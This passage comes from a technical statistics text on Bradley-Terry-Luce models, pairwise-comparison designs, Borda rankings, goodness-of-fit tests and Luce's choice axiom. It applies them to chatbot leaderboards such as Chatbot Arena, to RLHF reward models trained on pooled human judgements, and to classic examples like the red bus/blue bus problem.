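The weights q<sub>ij</sub> decide the compromise. If few people compare options 1 and 2, option 2's poor record against option 1 counts for less, and the order of options 2 and 3 reverses:

| Comparisons of 1 and 2, relative to each other pair | Log scores of 1, 2 and 3 | Fitted p<sub>12</sub> | Fitted p<sub>23</sub> | Fitted p<sub>13</sub> | Ranking |
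|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many | 1.32, 0, 0.26 | 0.790 | 0.435 | 0.743 | 1, 3, 2 |
| A tenth as many | 0.58, 0, −0.08 | 0.641 | 0.519 | 0.659 | 1, 2, 3 |
| None | 0.36, 0, −0.18 | 0.590 | 0.545 | 0.633 | 1, 2, 3 |

The reversal happens when people compare 1 with 2 about a fifth as often as each of the other pairs. It also happens when they compare 2 with 3 about three times as often as each of the other pairs, because the direct comparison then outweighs the indirect ones. The population's tastes are the same in every case, and collecting more data under the same design won't change the ranking.

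In the last row, the model fits both observed shares exactly because it can adjust two score differences to match two shares. It predicts 59% for the missing comparison, but the actual share is 90%.

None of this happens if BTL is true, because the true scores then fit every pair at once. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that maximum likelihood estimates still converge to the true scores under a wide range of uneven designs, even as the number of options grows. The design affects only how precise the estimates are. Part of their bound on the error for two options depends on the resistance between them when the comparisons are modeled as a network of electrical resistors. This resistance is low when many short chains of comparisons connect the two options.

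Chatbot rankings face uneven designs because comparing closely matched chatbots gives more information about their order. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how LMArena, under its earlier name, concentrated votes on such pairs. They propose dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so that every pair counts equally in the long run. In the second row of the table, this weighting would count each choice between 1 and 2 ten times and recover the scores in the first row.

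Reweighting can't supply data for a pair that nobody compared, and it doesn't correct for differences in taste between users who compare different pairs. Giving rare pairs large weights also makes the estimates noisier.

Chiang and colleagues define their scores as those of the closest BTL model, without assuming that BTL is true. The usual formula for standard errors does assume it, so they use "sandwich" standard errors, which are valid in large samples even if the model is false. A narrow confidence interval means that the closest model's score is known precisely, but that model may still predict some pairs badly.

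### Average win rates and the Borda count

When every pair is compared equally often, BTL scores always rank options by their average win rate. In the polarised population, these rates are 76.6% for option 1, 41.1% for option 3 and 32.2% for option 2, so the ranking is 1, 3, 2.

To see why, suppose that option a has a higher fitted score than option b. The model then predicts that a does better than b against each of the other options and that a beats b more than half the time, so a's predicted average win rate is higher. The fitted scores make each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins, so a's observed average is higher too.

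Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data pooled from people with different preferences, and they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. When everyone has a fixed ranking, the average win rate and the voting rule put the options in the same order.

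Despite this result, BTL is still needed when the design is uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of chatbot rankings, warns that raw win rates don't account for how strong each chatbot's opponents were. A weak chatbot that faced only weaker ones could have a high win rate.

An average win rate also depends on which options are on the list. If people choose only between options 2 and 3, option 2 comes first with a win rate of 54.5%. Adding option 1 puts option 3 ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about 2 and 3.

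Other ways of fitting BTL can disagree with maximum likelihood when the model is false. On the polarised shares with equal sampling, RankCentrality gives log scores of 1.44, 0 and 0.54, so it puts option 3 twice as far ahead of option 2 as maximum likelihood does. The order of the options can also differ. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) uses a spectral fit and proves that a small departure from BTL, of order 1/√n for n options, is enough to make the BTL ranking differ from the Borda ranking.

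### Reward models fitted to pooled judgements

Chatbot developers use BTL to learn what people want from a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to give each response a score, called a reward. The difference between two rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. The network can also score responses nobody has compared, which a table of scores can't do. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards.

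The comparisons usually come from many people, but the network's input doesn't identify who made each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rewards then rank responses by Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and a network that can give any reward to any response, so it holds only approximately in practice.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' pooled judgements makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students a great deal.

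In an experiment, they trained reward models on a data set in which some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. The harmlessness-only model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The pooled judgements differed here because people had different instructions, but the same problem arises when people have different tastes.

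Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They also show that the ranking can depend on how often each response is sampled. In one example, two equally common types of people judge three responses, and the first two responses appear equally often. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves response 1 above response 2. Response 2 wins 50.2% of direct comparisons with response 1, but response 1 does better than response 2 against response 3, and those comparisons count for more as response 3 becomes more common.

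Chatbot rankings pool different tastes in the same way. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted BTL to about 89,000 votes on 52 chatbots in 116 languages. The single ranking gave the chatbot that won the vote a probability of at least 70% in only 10.3% of votes, partly because the site tends to pair chatbots of similar strength. Separate rankings for each language fitted that language's votes much better.

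Some of that improvement may be overfitting, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, and a model with 51 free score differences can fit 50 votes closely whatever they are. But scores were less spread out for random groups of votes than for language groups, which suggests a real difference between languages if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it well. Two opposite rankings with large gaps between the scores would cover almost every vote that wasn't a tie, even if the voters had chosen by tossing coins.

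### The case for ranking by average win rate

Even when BTL is false, an option's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival. Someone choosing a single default chatbot for a varied group of users might reasonably want to know this chance.

The fitted order can also agree with the order by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two match if people's departures from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. The polarised population doesn't meet this requirement, because the two groups disagree far more about option 3 than about option 1. Yet if we treat each person's log scores as utilities, the averages are 3.52, 1.32 and 1.76, which put option 3 above option 2, as the fitted order does. By this measure, the fitted order is better than the direct majority's.

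The Borda count and average utility can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority, as with the Pell Grants. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Shirali and colleagues prefer average reward and object that the Borda count favours mediocre options. In their example, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. A medium summary gives everyone a reward of 1, while a long or short one gives a third of people 4 and everyone else nothing. Long and short summaries therefore have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, winning 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. Whether this is a flaw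 is debatable, because medium summaries win only narrowly and give everyone some reward.

Choosing average reward also requires data beyond anonymous comparisons, which Shirali and colleagues show can't identify it, however many there are. A second judgement from each person allows an approximate correction.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines scores directly as functions of the choice probabilities, so it does not need to assume that BTL is true. An analyst can choose average win rates, RankCentrality scores or the BTL scores closest to the observed log-odds, and then estimate them with valid confidence intervals. For the polarised shares, the closest BTL scores are 1.59, 0 and 0.43, which differ from both the maximum likelihood and the RankCentrality scores. Frauen and colleagues accept that no ranking method is best by every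 standard, so the analyst has to decide what the scores should measure. For a Borda ranking, that includes choosing the rivals and how much weight to give each.

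## Testing a one-score model on pairwise data

An analyst can fit BTL scores to almost any set of pairwise choices, so getting scores doesn't show that the model is right. To test the model, the analyst checks whether the differences between the observed choice shares and those predicted from the scores are larger than chance would explain. Frederick Mosteller published a test of this kind for Thurstone's model in 1951, and Ralph Bradley published one for BTL in 1954.

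### The chi-squared test

The test works like the earlier one for a coin. Suppose people made n<sub>ij</sub> choices between options i and j, that a share a<sub>ij</sub> of them went to i, and that the fitted scores predict f<sub>ij</sub>. Pearson's chi-squared statistic is

X² = Σ n<sub>ij</sub>(a<sub>ij</sub> − f<sub>ij</sub>)² / [f<sub>ij</sub>(1 − f<sub>ij</sub>)],

where the sum covers each pair once. Each term is what the coin formula gives for that pair when we add up its two outcomes.

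The likelihood-ratio statistic compares two log-likelihoods: the highest that BTL can reach, and the one we get by giving every pair its own probability. Twice the difference is

G² = 2 Σ n<sub>ij</sub> [a<sub>ij</sub> ln(a<sub>ij</sub>/f<sub>ij</sub>) + (1 − a<sub>ij</sub>) ln((1 − a<sub>ij</sub>)/(1 − f<sub>ij</sub>))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and fitted shares. If BTL is true and many choices are recorded for every pair, the two statistics are nearly equal and follow the same chi-squared distribution.

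On a full set of pairs, the degrees of freedom equal the number of restrictions that BTL places on the choice probabilities. There are n(n − 1)/2 shares and n − 1 score differences, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 restrictions. That is one for three options and 190 for Thurstone's 21 nationalities, where the test rejects the model at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 223. Thurstone's model has the same degrees of freedom because it also has one score per option.

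The polarised population from earlier sections is a good test case because the closest BTL model is off by 0.110 on each of the population's choice probabilities. Suppose 150 people each make one choice, 50 on each pair, and the observed shares exactly equal the true probabilities (which is why the counts below aren't whole numbers).

| Pair | Observed wins for the first option | Fitted wins | Pearson term | Likelihood-ratio term |
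|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 45.0 | 39.5 | 3.66 | 4.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 27.2 | 21.7 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 1 and 3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 3.18 | 2.94 |
| Total | | | 9.31 | 9.71 |

Both statistics are far above the critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects BTL. If BTL were true, a statistic this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. When the shares stay the same, the statistics are proportional to the number of choices. With 20 choices per pair, they would be 3.7 and 3.9, just below and just above the critical value.

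### Why only cycles carry evidence

The three-option test checks the product rule, under which the log-odds around a cycle sum to zero. In the polarised population they are 2.20, 0.18 and −0.54, which sum to 1.83, so three independent choices are 6.3 times as likely to produce this cycle as the reverse one. With 50 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is 0.62. Dividing 1.83 by 0.62 and squaring gives about 8.6, a third version of the same statistic.

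Pairwise data can test BTL only if the compared pairs form a cycle. If nobody compares options 1 and 3, BTL fits the other two shares exactly, and both statistics are zero whatever people's tastes are. In general, if the comparisons link all the options, the test has degrees of freedom equal to the number of compared pairs minus (n − 1). The second task in the snack experiment, in which subjects compared each snack with the same candy bar, has zero degrees of freedom, so its pooled shares can't provide evidence against BTL. The earlier design with four options compared in a ring has one degree of freedom.

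Singh and Davidov (2026) build the tests in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* on this idea. They study comparisons with a numerical outcome, such as a winning margin, and split the average outcomes into a part that score differences explain and a cyclic part. The same split works for log-odds. In the polarised population, the cyclic part is a third of 1.83, or 0.61, for each pair. Subtracting it leaves log scores of 1.59, 0 and 0.43, the same scores that came closest to the observed log-odds in the previous section.

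A departure from BTL that involves only a few options gets harder to detect as the list grows. If it raises the expected statistic by 9, a test with one degree of freedom rejects BTL about 85% of the time. The test for the 17 snacks has 120 degrees of freedom and rejects BTL only about 15% of the time for the same departure, because its statistic also includes chance variation from all the other cycles.

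Pairs with very few comparisons make this worse. Singh and Davidov simulated comparisons among 30 options, with 10 or 20 comparisons for a few pairs and at most five for the rest. The only cyclic triple was made up of pairs with 20 comparisons each. A test that used every pair detected it 11% of the time, compared with 68% for a test that used only pairs with at least 10 comparisons.

They also applied their main test to nine seasons of National Basketball Association results and rejected the model with a single score per team in every season. The cycles were not a very stable feature of the teams, since 51% of the teams in cycles one season were in cycles again the next, compared with 39% of the other teams. Injuries and trades during a season could produce some of the cycles.

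### Counting violations of transitivity

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed an approach that does not require a curve. It counts the triples of options in which the majority choices form a cycle. One-score models do not allow such cycles in the underlying choice probabilities, so the count can reveal a failure of all one-score models, not just BTL.

However, the count leaves out the size of each majority and so loses most of the evidence. In the polarised population, majorities prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, so the count is zero, although the chi-squared test rejects BTL with only 50 choices per pair. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations, with 30 options and ten comparisons per pair, a test based on the count detected the cyclic part 7.8% of the time, and their own test detected it 81.8% of the time.

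Counting violations of strong stochastic transitivity is more sensitive, and it would flag the polarised population, in which p<sub>13</sub> is well below p<sub>12</sub>. But chance alone produces many violations. Suppose people have no preference among three options and choose by tossing a coin. Ignoring exact ties, a quarter of samples will contain a majority cycle. In the rest, the majorities rank the options, and strong transitivity requires the majority for the top option over the bottom one to be the largest of the three. By symmetry, this happens in only a third of those samples. Three quarters of all samples therefore violate a condition that the true probabilities satisfy, so a raw count is hard to interpret without knowing how many violations to expect by chance.

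*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether choices by language models satisfy strong transitivity. It found violations that remained significant (p < 0.01) for every combination of model and data set after controls for the system prompt, the order of the options and their labels. Since each data set came from a single language model, differences between people can't explain the violations. The result rules out one score per option, but the model could still be drawing from several rankings, as the title suggests.

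A test may find no violation only because the sample is too small. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore takes as its null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, so a rejection is evidence that majorities put the options in a consistent order. The statistic measures how much less probable the data become under the best-fitting set of probabilities that contains a cycle. Toyoda proves that when every pair is compared the same large number of times, the 5% critical value is about 4.23, however many options there are.

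The easiest way to create a cycle in the polarised shares is to lower the share of option 1 over option 3 from 63.3% to just under half. With 50 choices per pair, the statistic is 3.6, which is too small to reject the null hypothesis. So the same data are enough to reject BTL but not to establish even that the majorities are transitive, which would take about 60 choices per pair. Establishing that would still not establish a one-score model, which requires the strong form of transitivity. Toyoda leaves a test that could verify the strong form to future work.

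### How small a departure can a test detect?

The chi-squared approximation needs many choices on each pair, but data on many options often have only a few per pair. The approximation also doesn't show how far the truth must be from BTL before rejection becomes likely. Makur and Singh (2024) answer this question for BTL, and their 2025 paper extends the answer to Thurstone's model and other known curves.

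The test first needs a measure of the distance between the true choice probabilities and the model. For a given set of scores, each ordered pair of options has a gap between its true choice probability and the one the model gives. The square root of the sum of the squared gaps is then divided by n. The distance is the smallest value that any set of scores can achieve, and it is roughly the size of a typical gap. For the polarised population, it is about 0.09.

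The null hypothesis is that the distance is zero, and the alternative is that it is at least some number ε. Makur and Singh look for the test that minimizes the sum of the highest probability of rejecting a true model and the highest probability of missing a distance of ε or more. A test that always rejects or never rejects has a sum of 1. The detection threshold is the smallest ε at which some test brings the sum down to 1/2.

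When each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has k choices, the detection threshold is of order 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that their test succeeds when the distance is a large enough multiple of 1/√(nk), and that no test can succeed reliably when it is a small enough multiple.

A rough calculation explains the formula. If the typical gap is ε, the squared gaps over about n² ordered pairs add up to n²ε². Sampling makes each squared gap fluctuate by about 1/k. These fluctuations partly cancel over n² pairs, so they total about n/k, and errors in the n fitted scores add a similar amount. The signal exceeds the noise when n²ε² > n/k, or ε > 1/√(nk).

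The number of choices per pair therefore doesn't have to grow. With k fixed, going from 20 options to 80 halves the smallest typical gap that a test can detect. Each pair provides little information, but there are 16.6 times as many pairs.

The gain depends on the departure being spread over many pairs. Suppose the polarised triple is part of a list of 100 options, and BTL fits every other pair perfectly. The distance is then at most about 0.003, while 1/√(nk) is about 0.03 with 12 choices per pair. Singh and Davidov reach a similar conclusion from their own theory, showing that tests over the whole list can't detect cycles if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of options.

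### The split-sample statistic

To estimate the squared distance, Makur and Singh proceed as follows:

1. Split the choices on each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to the first half and calculate the fitted probability f<sub>ij</sub> for each pair.
3. In the second half, count the number m of choices on the pair and the number Z that went to i.
4. Calculate Z(Z − 1)/[m(m − 1)] − 2f<sub>ij</sub>Z/m + f<sub>ij</sub>² for each pair, and add up the results.
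5. Reject the model if the total is above a threshold.

The first term of the formula in step 4 is the proportion of pairs of choices in which both went to i, which on average equals the square of the true probability. If the first term were the squared share, (Z/m)², the formula would give the squared gap between the observed share and the fitted one, which sampling noise makes too large on average.

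For example, suppose 9 of 10 choices went to option 1 and the model predicted 0.79. The squared gap is (0.9 − 0.79)² = 0.0121. The formula removes the 0.01 that noise is expected to add, giving 72/90 − 2(0.79)(0.9) + 0.79² = 0.0021. The result for a single pair can be negative, but the total over all pairs should be close to zero if the model is true.

Splitting the data allows the scores to be estimated from one set of choices and tested on another, as the proof requires. In practice, splitting wastes data. In a simulation by Makur and Singh, a version of the test without splitting made fewer errors in total.

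The theory gives the order of magnitude of the threshold but not its exact value. To find it, the analyst can simulate many data sets from BTL models with random scores and the same number of choices per pair, and use the value that the test statistic exceeds in 5% of them. Makur and Singh also propose a method that searches the data for choices that form a cycle, such as 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and replaces them with the reverse cycle. BTL makes the two directions equally likely, so repeating this many times produces shuffled data that resemble BTL data, and the analyst can set the threshold from their test statistics. The two methods gave similar thresholds in the simulations.

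### Designs with missing pairs

No test can show whether a pair that nobody compared would fit the model. When many pairs are missing, the detection threshold is also less certain. The split-sample test still works for distances of order 1/√(nk), even if the comparisons don't link all the options. But when each option is compared with only a small fixed number of others, Makur and Singh prove detection impossible only at much smaller distances, of order 1/√(n²k). It isn't known whether a better test could detect distances between these two orders.

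The guarantee is also weaker than it looks on such designs, because the distance formula divides by n even though each option has few comparisons. If each option meets d rivals, the average gap on the observed pairs must be about 1/√(dk) for the guarantee to apply. Adding options then helps only if each option also meets more rivals.

The earlier BTL test by Makur and Singh places stricter conditions on the design. Options must have similar numbers of rivals, and no large group may have only a few links to the rest. A random selection of pairs usually meets these conditions if each option has somewhat more than log n rivals on average. The test then needs about kn log n choices in total, roughly as many as accurate score estimates require, instead of about kn².

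### Tests on chatbot votes

Makur and Singh applied the split-sample test to votes from Chatbot Arena, which they call the LMSYS data. They tested groups of 5 to 21 chatbots, chosen because they appeared most often, left out pairs with fewer than 30 votes and used at most 200 votes per pair. They repeated the test with many random splits of the same votes. The statistic exceeded the BTL threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups and about 60% for 21 chatbots. The results for Thurstone's model followed the same pattern.

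All the splits reuse the same votes, so rejecting BTL in 60% of them is much weaker evidence than rejecting it in 60% of independent samples. The percentages are also not probabilities that BTL is false. By the formula above, a test on 21 chatbots can detect a typical gap about half as large as a test on 5 can, so the rise from 10% to 60% doesn't mean that BTL fits large groups worse. Makur and Singh suggest that rating chatbots in groups of about nine would give an accurate model, but the better fit in small groups may partly reflect the test's lower power there.

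If BTL does fail for the 21 chatbots, there are several possible reasons:

- The order of the answers may matter. The test counts votes with chatbot A's answer first separately from votes with B's first, and BTL requires both to have the same probability. If voters favour the first answer, the model fails even when nobody disagrees about the chatbots. In sport, Makur and Singh rejected BTL for most periods in 19 years of cricket results, and attribute this partly to home advantage.
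- Voters may have different tastes. Each voter could follow BTL with their own scores, as in the polarised population.
- Prompts differ. One chatbot may be better at code and another at poetry, so one score would not describe either even if all voters had the same tastes.
- Individual voters may be intransitive, for example because they judge different pairs by different qualities.

The test also assumes that all votes are independent. Moondra and colleagues point out that the Arena data don't identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes. Such repeated votes could make the test reject a true model too often, as in the earlier coin example.

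*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in the Arena log-odds is cyclic. The cyclic share was significantly larger than BTL would produce by chance with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) and with a minimum of 200 (p = 0.008), but the excess was not significant at the 5% level when ties counted as half a win for each side. On coding prompts the share was 8.1%, against 4.5% expected by chance, and on mathematical prompts there was no excess, but splitting the votes by subject left too few for a firm conclusion. The paper attributes the cycles to voters' limited attention, while accepting that pooling different prompts and voters could also cause them. Cycles in the log-odds are evidence against every set of BTL scores, but a one-score model with a different curve might still fit, so the paper overstates the result when it describes it as a rejection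 of every possible single score.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) avoid too many degrees of freedom by testing one specific departure from BTL. They suspected that votes between closely related chatbots would be more lopsided than BTL predicts, so they multiplied the score difference by a separate factor for each of three kinds of pair: two versions of the same chatbot, two sizes from the same generation, and other pairs from the same company. BTL is the special case in which all three factors are 1, so the likelihood-ratio test has only three degrees of freedom, with a critical value of 7.81.

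On 1.14 million votes without ties, the statistic was 177.6. The estimated factors were 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a statistic of 13.3 (p = 0.004).

Bakshi and colleagues also found that the votes varied more than independent choices should. In the larger data set, Pearson's statistic was 1.71 times its degrees of freedom, whereas a correct model with independent votes should give a ratio of about 1. Repeated votes from the same people could cause this, and so could departures from BTL that the three factors don't capture. Dividing 177.6 by 1.71 to adjust for the extra variation still leaves 104, so that variation can't explain the rejection.

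Correcting for the departure that led to the rejection barely changed the ranking of the chatbots. With over a million votes, a test can detect departures that hardly matter. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because the odds calculated from the plain scores are about 9% too close to even for related chatbots.

The extra factors remained above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for the mix of prompts and changes over time, which makes those explanations less likely. Differences between voters are harder to rule out. Voters may disagree about a style that two related chatbots share. This disagreement doesn't affect the choice between those two, but it pulls the pooled votes towards an even split when either faces a chatbot with another style. A single voter who finds similar answers easier to compare would produce the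 same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues conclude that the Arena votes aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

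## Luce's choice axiom in larger menus, and tests of it

Commuters, shoppers and voters usually have more than two options. Luce's formula also covers these larger menus, but it assumes a strict relationship between people's choices from different menus. Data on pairs alone can't show whether that relationship holds.

### The axiom and the formula

As before, p(a | A) is the probability of choosing option a from menu A. Let B be a smaller menu made up of some of A's options, including a, and let p(B | A) be the probability that a choice from A is one of the options in B. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give Luce's choice axiom as

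p(a | A) = p(a | B) · p(B | A).

Suppose that 40% of a restaurant's diners order fish from the full menu, and that trout gets 25% of the orders on days when the kitchen serves only fish. The axiom then requires trout to get 10% of the orders from the full menu.

The axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options are the same on every menu:

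p(a | A) / p(b | A) = p(a,b) / p(b,a).

If every pairwise probability is positive, either condition leads to Luce's formula:

1. Let B contain only a and b. The axiom gives p(a | A) = p(a,b) · p(B | A) and p(b | A) = p(b,a) · p(B | A). If p(a | A) were zero, p(B | A) would have to be zero too, and so would p(b | A). The same would be true for every other b on the menu, which is impossible because the probabilities sum to 1. So they are all positive, and dividing the first equation by the second gives IIA.
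2. Choose a reference option r and define v(x) as the odds of x against r in a pair, with v(r) = 1. On any menu that includes r, IIA gives p(x | A) = v(x) · p(r | A). Since the probabilities sum to 1, p(x | A) is v(x) divided by the sum of the scores on the menu.
3. If a menu doesn't include r, add it. By IIA, this leaves the odds between x and y unchanged at v(x)/v(y), so the formula holds on the original menu too.

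Conversely, Luce's formula satisfies the axiom, because the total score of B cancels when we multiply p(a | B) by p(B | A).

IIA restricts pairwise choices only indirectly, because a menu of two has no other options. It implies the product rule because the menu of all three options links the three pairs. The tests in the previous section check this rule, and if pairwise choices violate it, the axiom is false. But choices that satisfy the rule may still violate the axiom on larger menus. For example, the group of 15 people described earlier fits BTL on every pair but not on the full menu.

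### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using an example about two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Later authors replaced the recordings with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, and the commuter is indifferent between the two buses. All three options have equal scores, so Luce's formula gives each a probability of 1/3, down from 1/2 for the car. It seems much more likely that the car would stay at 1/2 and the two buses would split the rest.

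Hahn, Hausman and Lustig (2017), in *Specification Test on Mixed Logit Models*, mention that Hausman had thought the red bus/blue bus example too extreme until he discovered that Santa Monica has two bus operators with overlapping routes, one with red buses and one with blue.

More generally, IIA requires a new option to take the same proportion of choices from every existing option. A new tram that attracts 10% of all journeys must take 10% of the car journeys and 10% of the bus journeys, however much it resembles a bus.

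The axiom can fail because of how one person thinks. A commuter might toss a coin between car and bus, and toss another to choose the colour if it comes up bus. It can also fail in a population in which everyone obeys it. Suppose half the commuters are car-lovers, who give the car a score of 99 and each bus a score of 1. The other half are bus-lovers, who give the car 1 and each bus 99. The percentages choosing each option are then:

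| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's formula with equal scores | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One commuter who tosses two coins | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Car-lovers | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bus-lovers | 0.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Both groups pooled | 49.3 | 25.4 | 25.4 |

When only the car and the red bus are available, the pooled choices split evenly, as they do for the other two pairs. A BTL agent with equal scores therefore fits all the pairwise data perfectly but predicts the shares on the menu of three badly. The pooled shares on that menu are almost the same as those of the commuter with two coins, so a violation of the axiom by pooled shares doesn't show whether any individual violates it.

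### Tversky's reply and Luce's defence

In 1972 Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model of how one person might treat similar options. Each option has a set of aspects, such as being a bus or being red, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left, ignoring aspects that all the remaining options share.

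For example, let "car" and "bus" each have a weight of 1 and each colour a weight of 0.02. With all three options, the weights add up to 2.04, so the car has a probability of 1/2.04, or 49%, and each bus has 25.5%. The second bus barely lowers the car's probability because the only aspect it adds is its colour, which has little weight. If no two options share an aspect, the first aspect drawn determines the choice, and the model reduces to Luce's formula.

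By 1977 Luce was defending the axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard of rationality for choices that vary. He called it a natural counterpart of Kenneth Arrow's principle that adding inferior options to a menu shouldn't change what a person chooses.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a version of this claim, in which choices satisfy the axiom exactly when two conditions hold. First, the options with positive probability on each menu are the best ones according to some consistent preference. Second, removing some of these options increases the probabilities of the rest in the same proportion.

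The theorem makes Luce's comparison precise, but it doesn't resolve Debreu's objection. Every option in the bus example has a positive probability, so all of them count as equally good and the first condition holds automatically. The disagreement is about the second condition, and it's hard to see why a commuter who regards the two buses as the same thing would be irrational to violate it. The condition is even less convincing as a standard for pooled choices, since the car-lovers and the bus-lovers all satisfy it but their pooled choices violate it.

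### Re-estimating the model without one option

The most direct test is to offer two different menus to the same kind of people and compare the odds of choosing one option over another. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that Luce considered comparing a pair with a menu of three and estimated that this would take thousands of choices. The number depends on the size of the violation. If adding the blue bus doubles the odds of choosing the car over the red bus, about 160 choices from each menu give 80% power at the 5% level. If it raises the odds by only 10%, about 8,600 from each menu are needed.

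In many surveys everyone has the same menu, so this comparison is impossible. *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) proposed a test for such data that became the most widely used test of IIA. The multinomial logit model is Luce's formula with log scores that depend on features, such as an option's cost or a person's household size. Each feature has a coefficient that is the same for everyone. The analyst estimates the coefficients from all the data, then removes everyone who chose a particular option and re-estimates the coefficients from the rest. Under IIA, both sets of estimates should be close to the true values.

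For a single coefficient, let θ<sub>f</sub> be the estimate from the full sample and θ<sub>r</sub> the one from the restricted sample. The statistic is

T = (θ<sub>r</sub> − θ<sub>f</sub>)² / [Var(θ<sub>r</sub>) − Var(θ<sub>f</sub>)].

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates. If the model is true, θ<sub>f</sub> is as precise as a large-sample estimate can be. The gap must then be uncorrelated with θ<sub>f</sub>, since an analyst could otherwise use the gap to make θ<sub>f</sub> more precise. The variance of the gap is therefore the variance of θ<sub>r</sub> minus the variance of θ<sub>f</sub>. With several coefficients, covariance matrices replace the variances, and the statistic's degrees of freedom usually equal the number of coefficients compared.

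Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they removed the households without a dryer, the coefficient on operating cost almost tripled. The discount rate implied by households' choices, which measures how heavily they weigh the purchase price against later running costs, fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. The test statistic was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the critical value of 12.6.

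They described the result as a joint test of IIA and the choice of features, so a rejection could mean that either was wrong. Differences in taste could also cause a rejection. Hahn and colleagues explain that removing the people who chose an option changes the mix of tastes in the sample. For example, if some households care more about running costs than others, dryer owners may not be typical of all households. The coefficients can then change even if every household obeys IIA.

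Hahn and colleagues adapt the test to the mixed logit model, in which each person follows Luce's formula with their own scores. Their version accounts for how removing people changes the distribution of tastes. A rejection then suggests that individuals violate IIA or that the assumption about how tastes vary is wrong.

### When dropping people can't reveal a failure of IIA

Dropping the people who chose an option from the data is different from removing that option from the menu. In the pooled bus example, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus are 1.94 to 1 when all three options are available. If an analyst drops everyone who chose the blue bus, the odds among the rest are still 1.94 to 1, so the two estimates agree and the test shows no violation of the axiom. But if the city removed the blue bus, the odds would fall to 1 to 1.

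The statistician Paul Allison makes the same objection on the Statistical Horizons website, using the 1992 US presidential election. Ross Perot was on the ballot in every state, so everyone who voted for Bill Clinton or George Bush could have voted for Perot. If the model gives every type of voter its own set of scores, dropping Perot's voters can never change the estimates, so no test is possible. Tests therefore depend on restricting how the features affect the scores.

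Allison nevertheless accepts that the comparison can sometimes reveal a wrong model. Suppose voters first decide whether to support Perot, and those who don't then choose between Clinton and Bush, with each decision following its own logistic curve. With more data, the estimates that leave out Perot's voters approach the correct coefficients for the second decision, but the full-sample estimates don't. Rouwendal (2017), in *Specification Tests for The Multinomial Logit Model Revisited*, argues instead that these tests reveal only mistakes in how the model relates scores to features, not failures of IIA.

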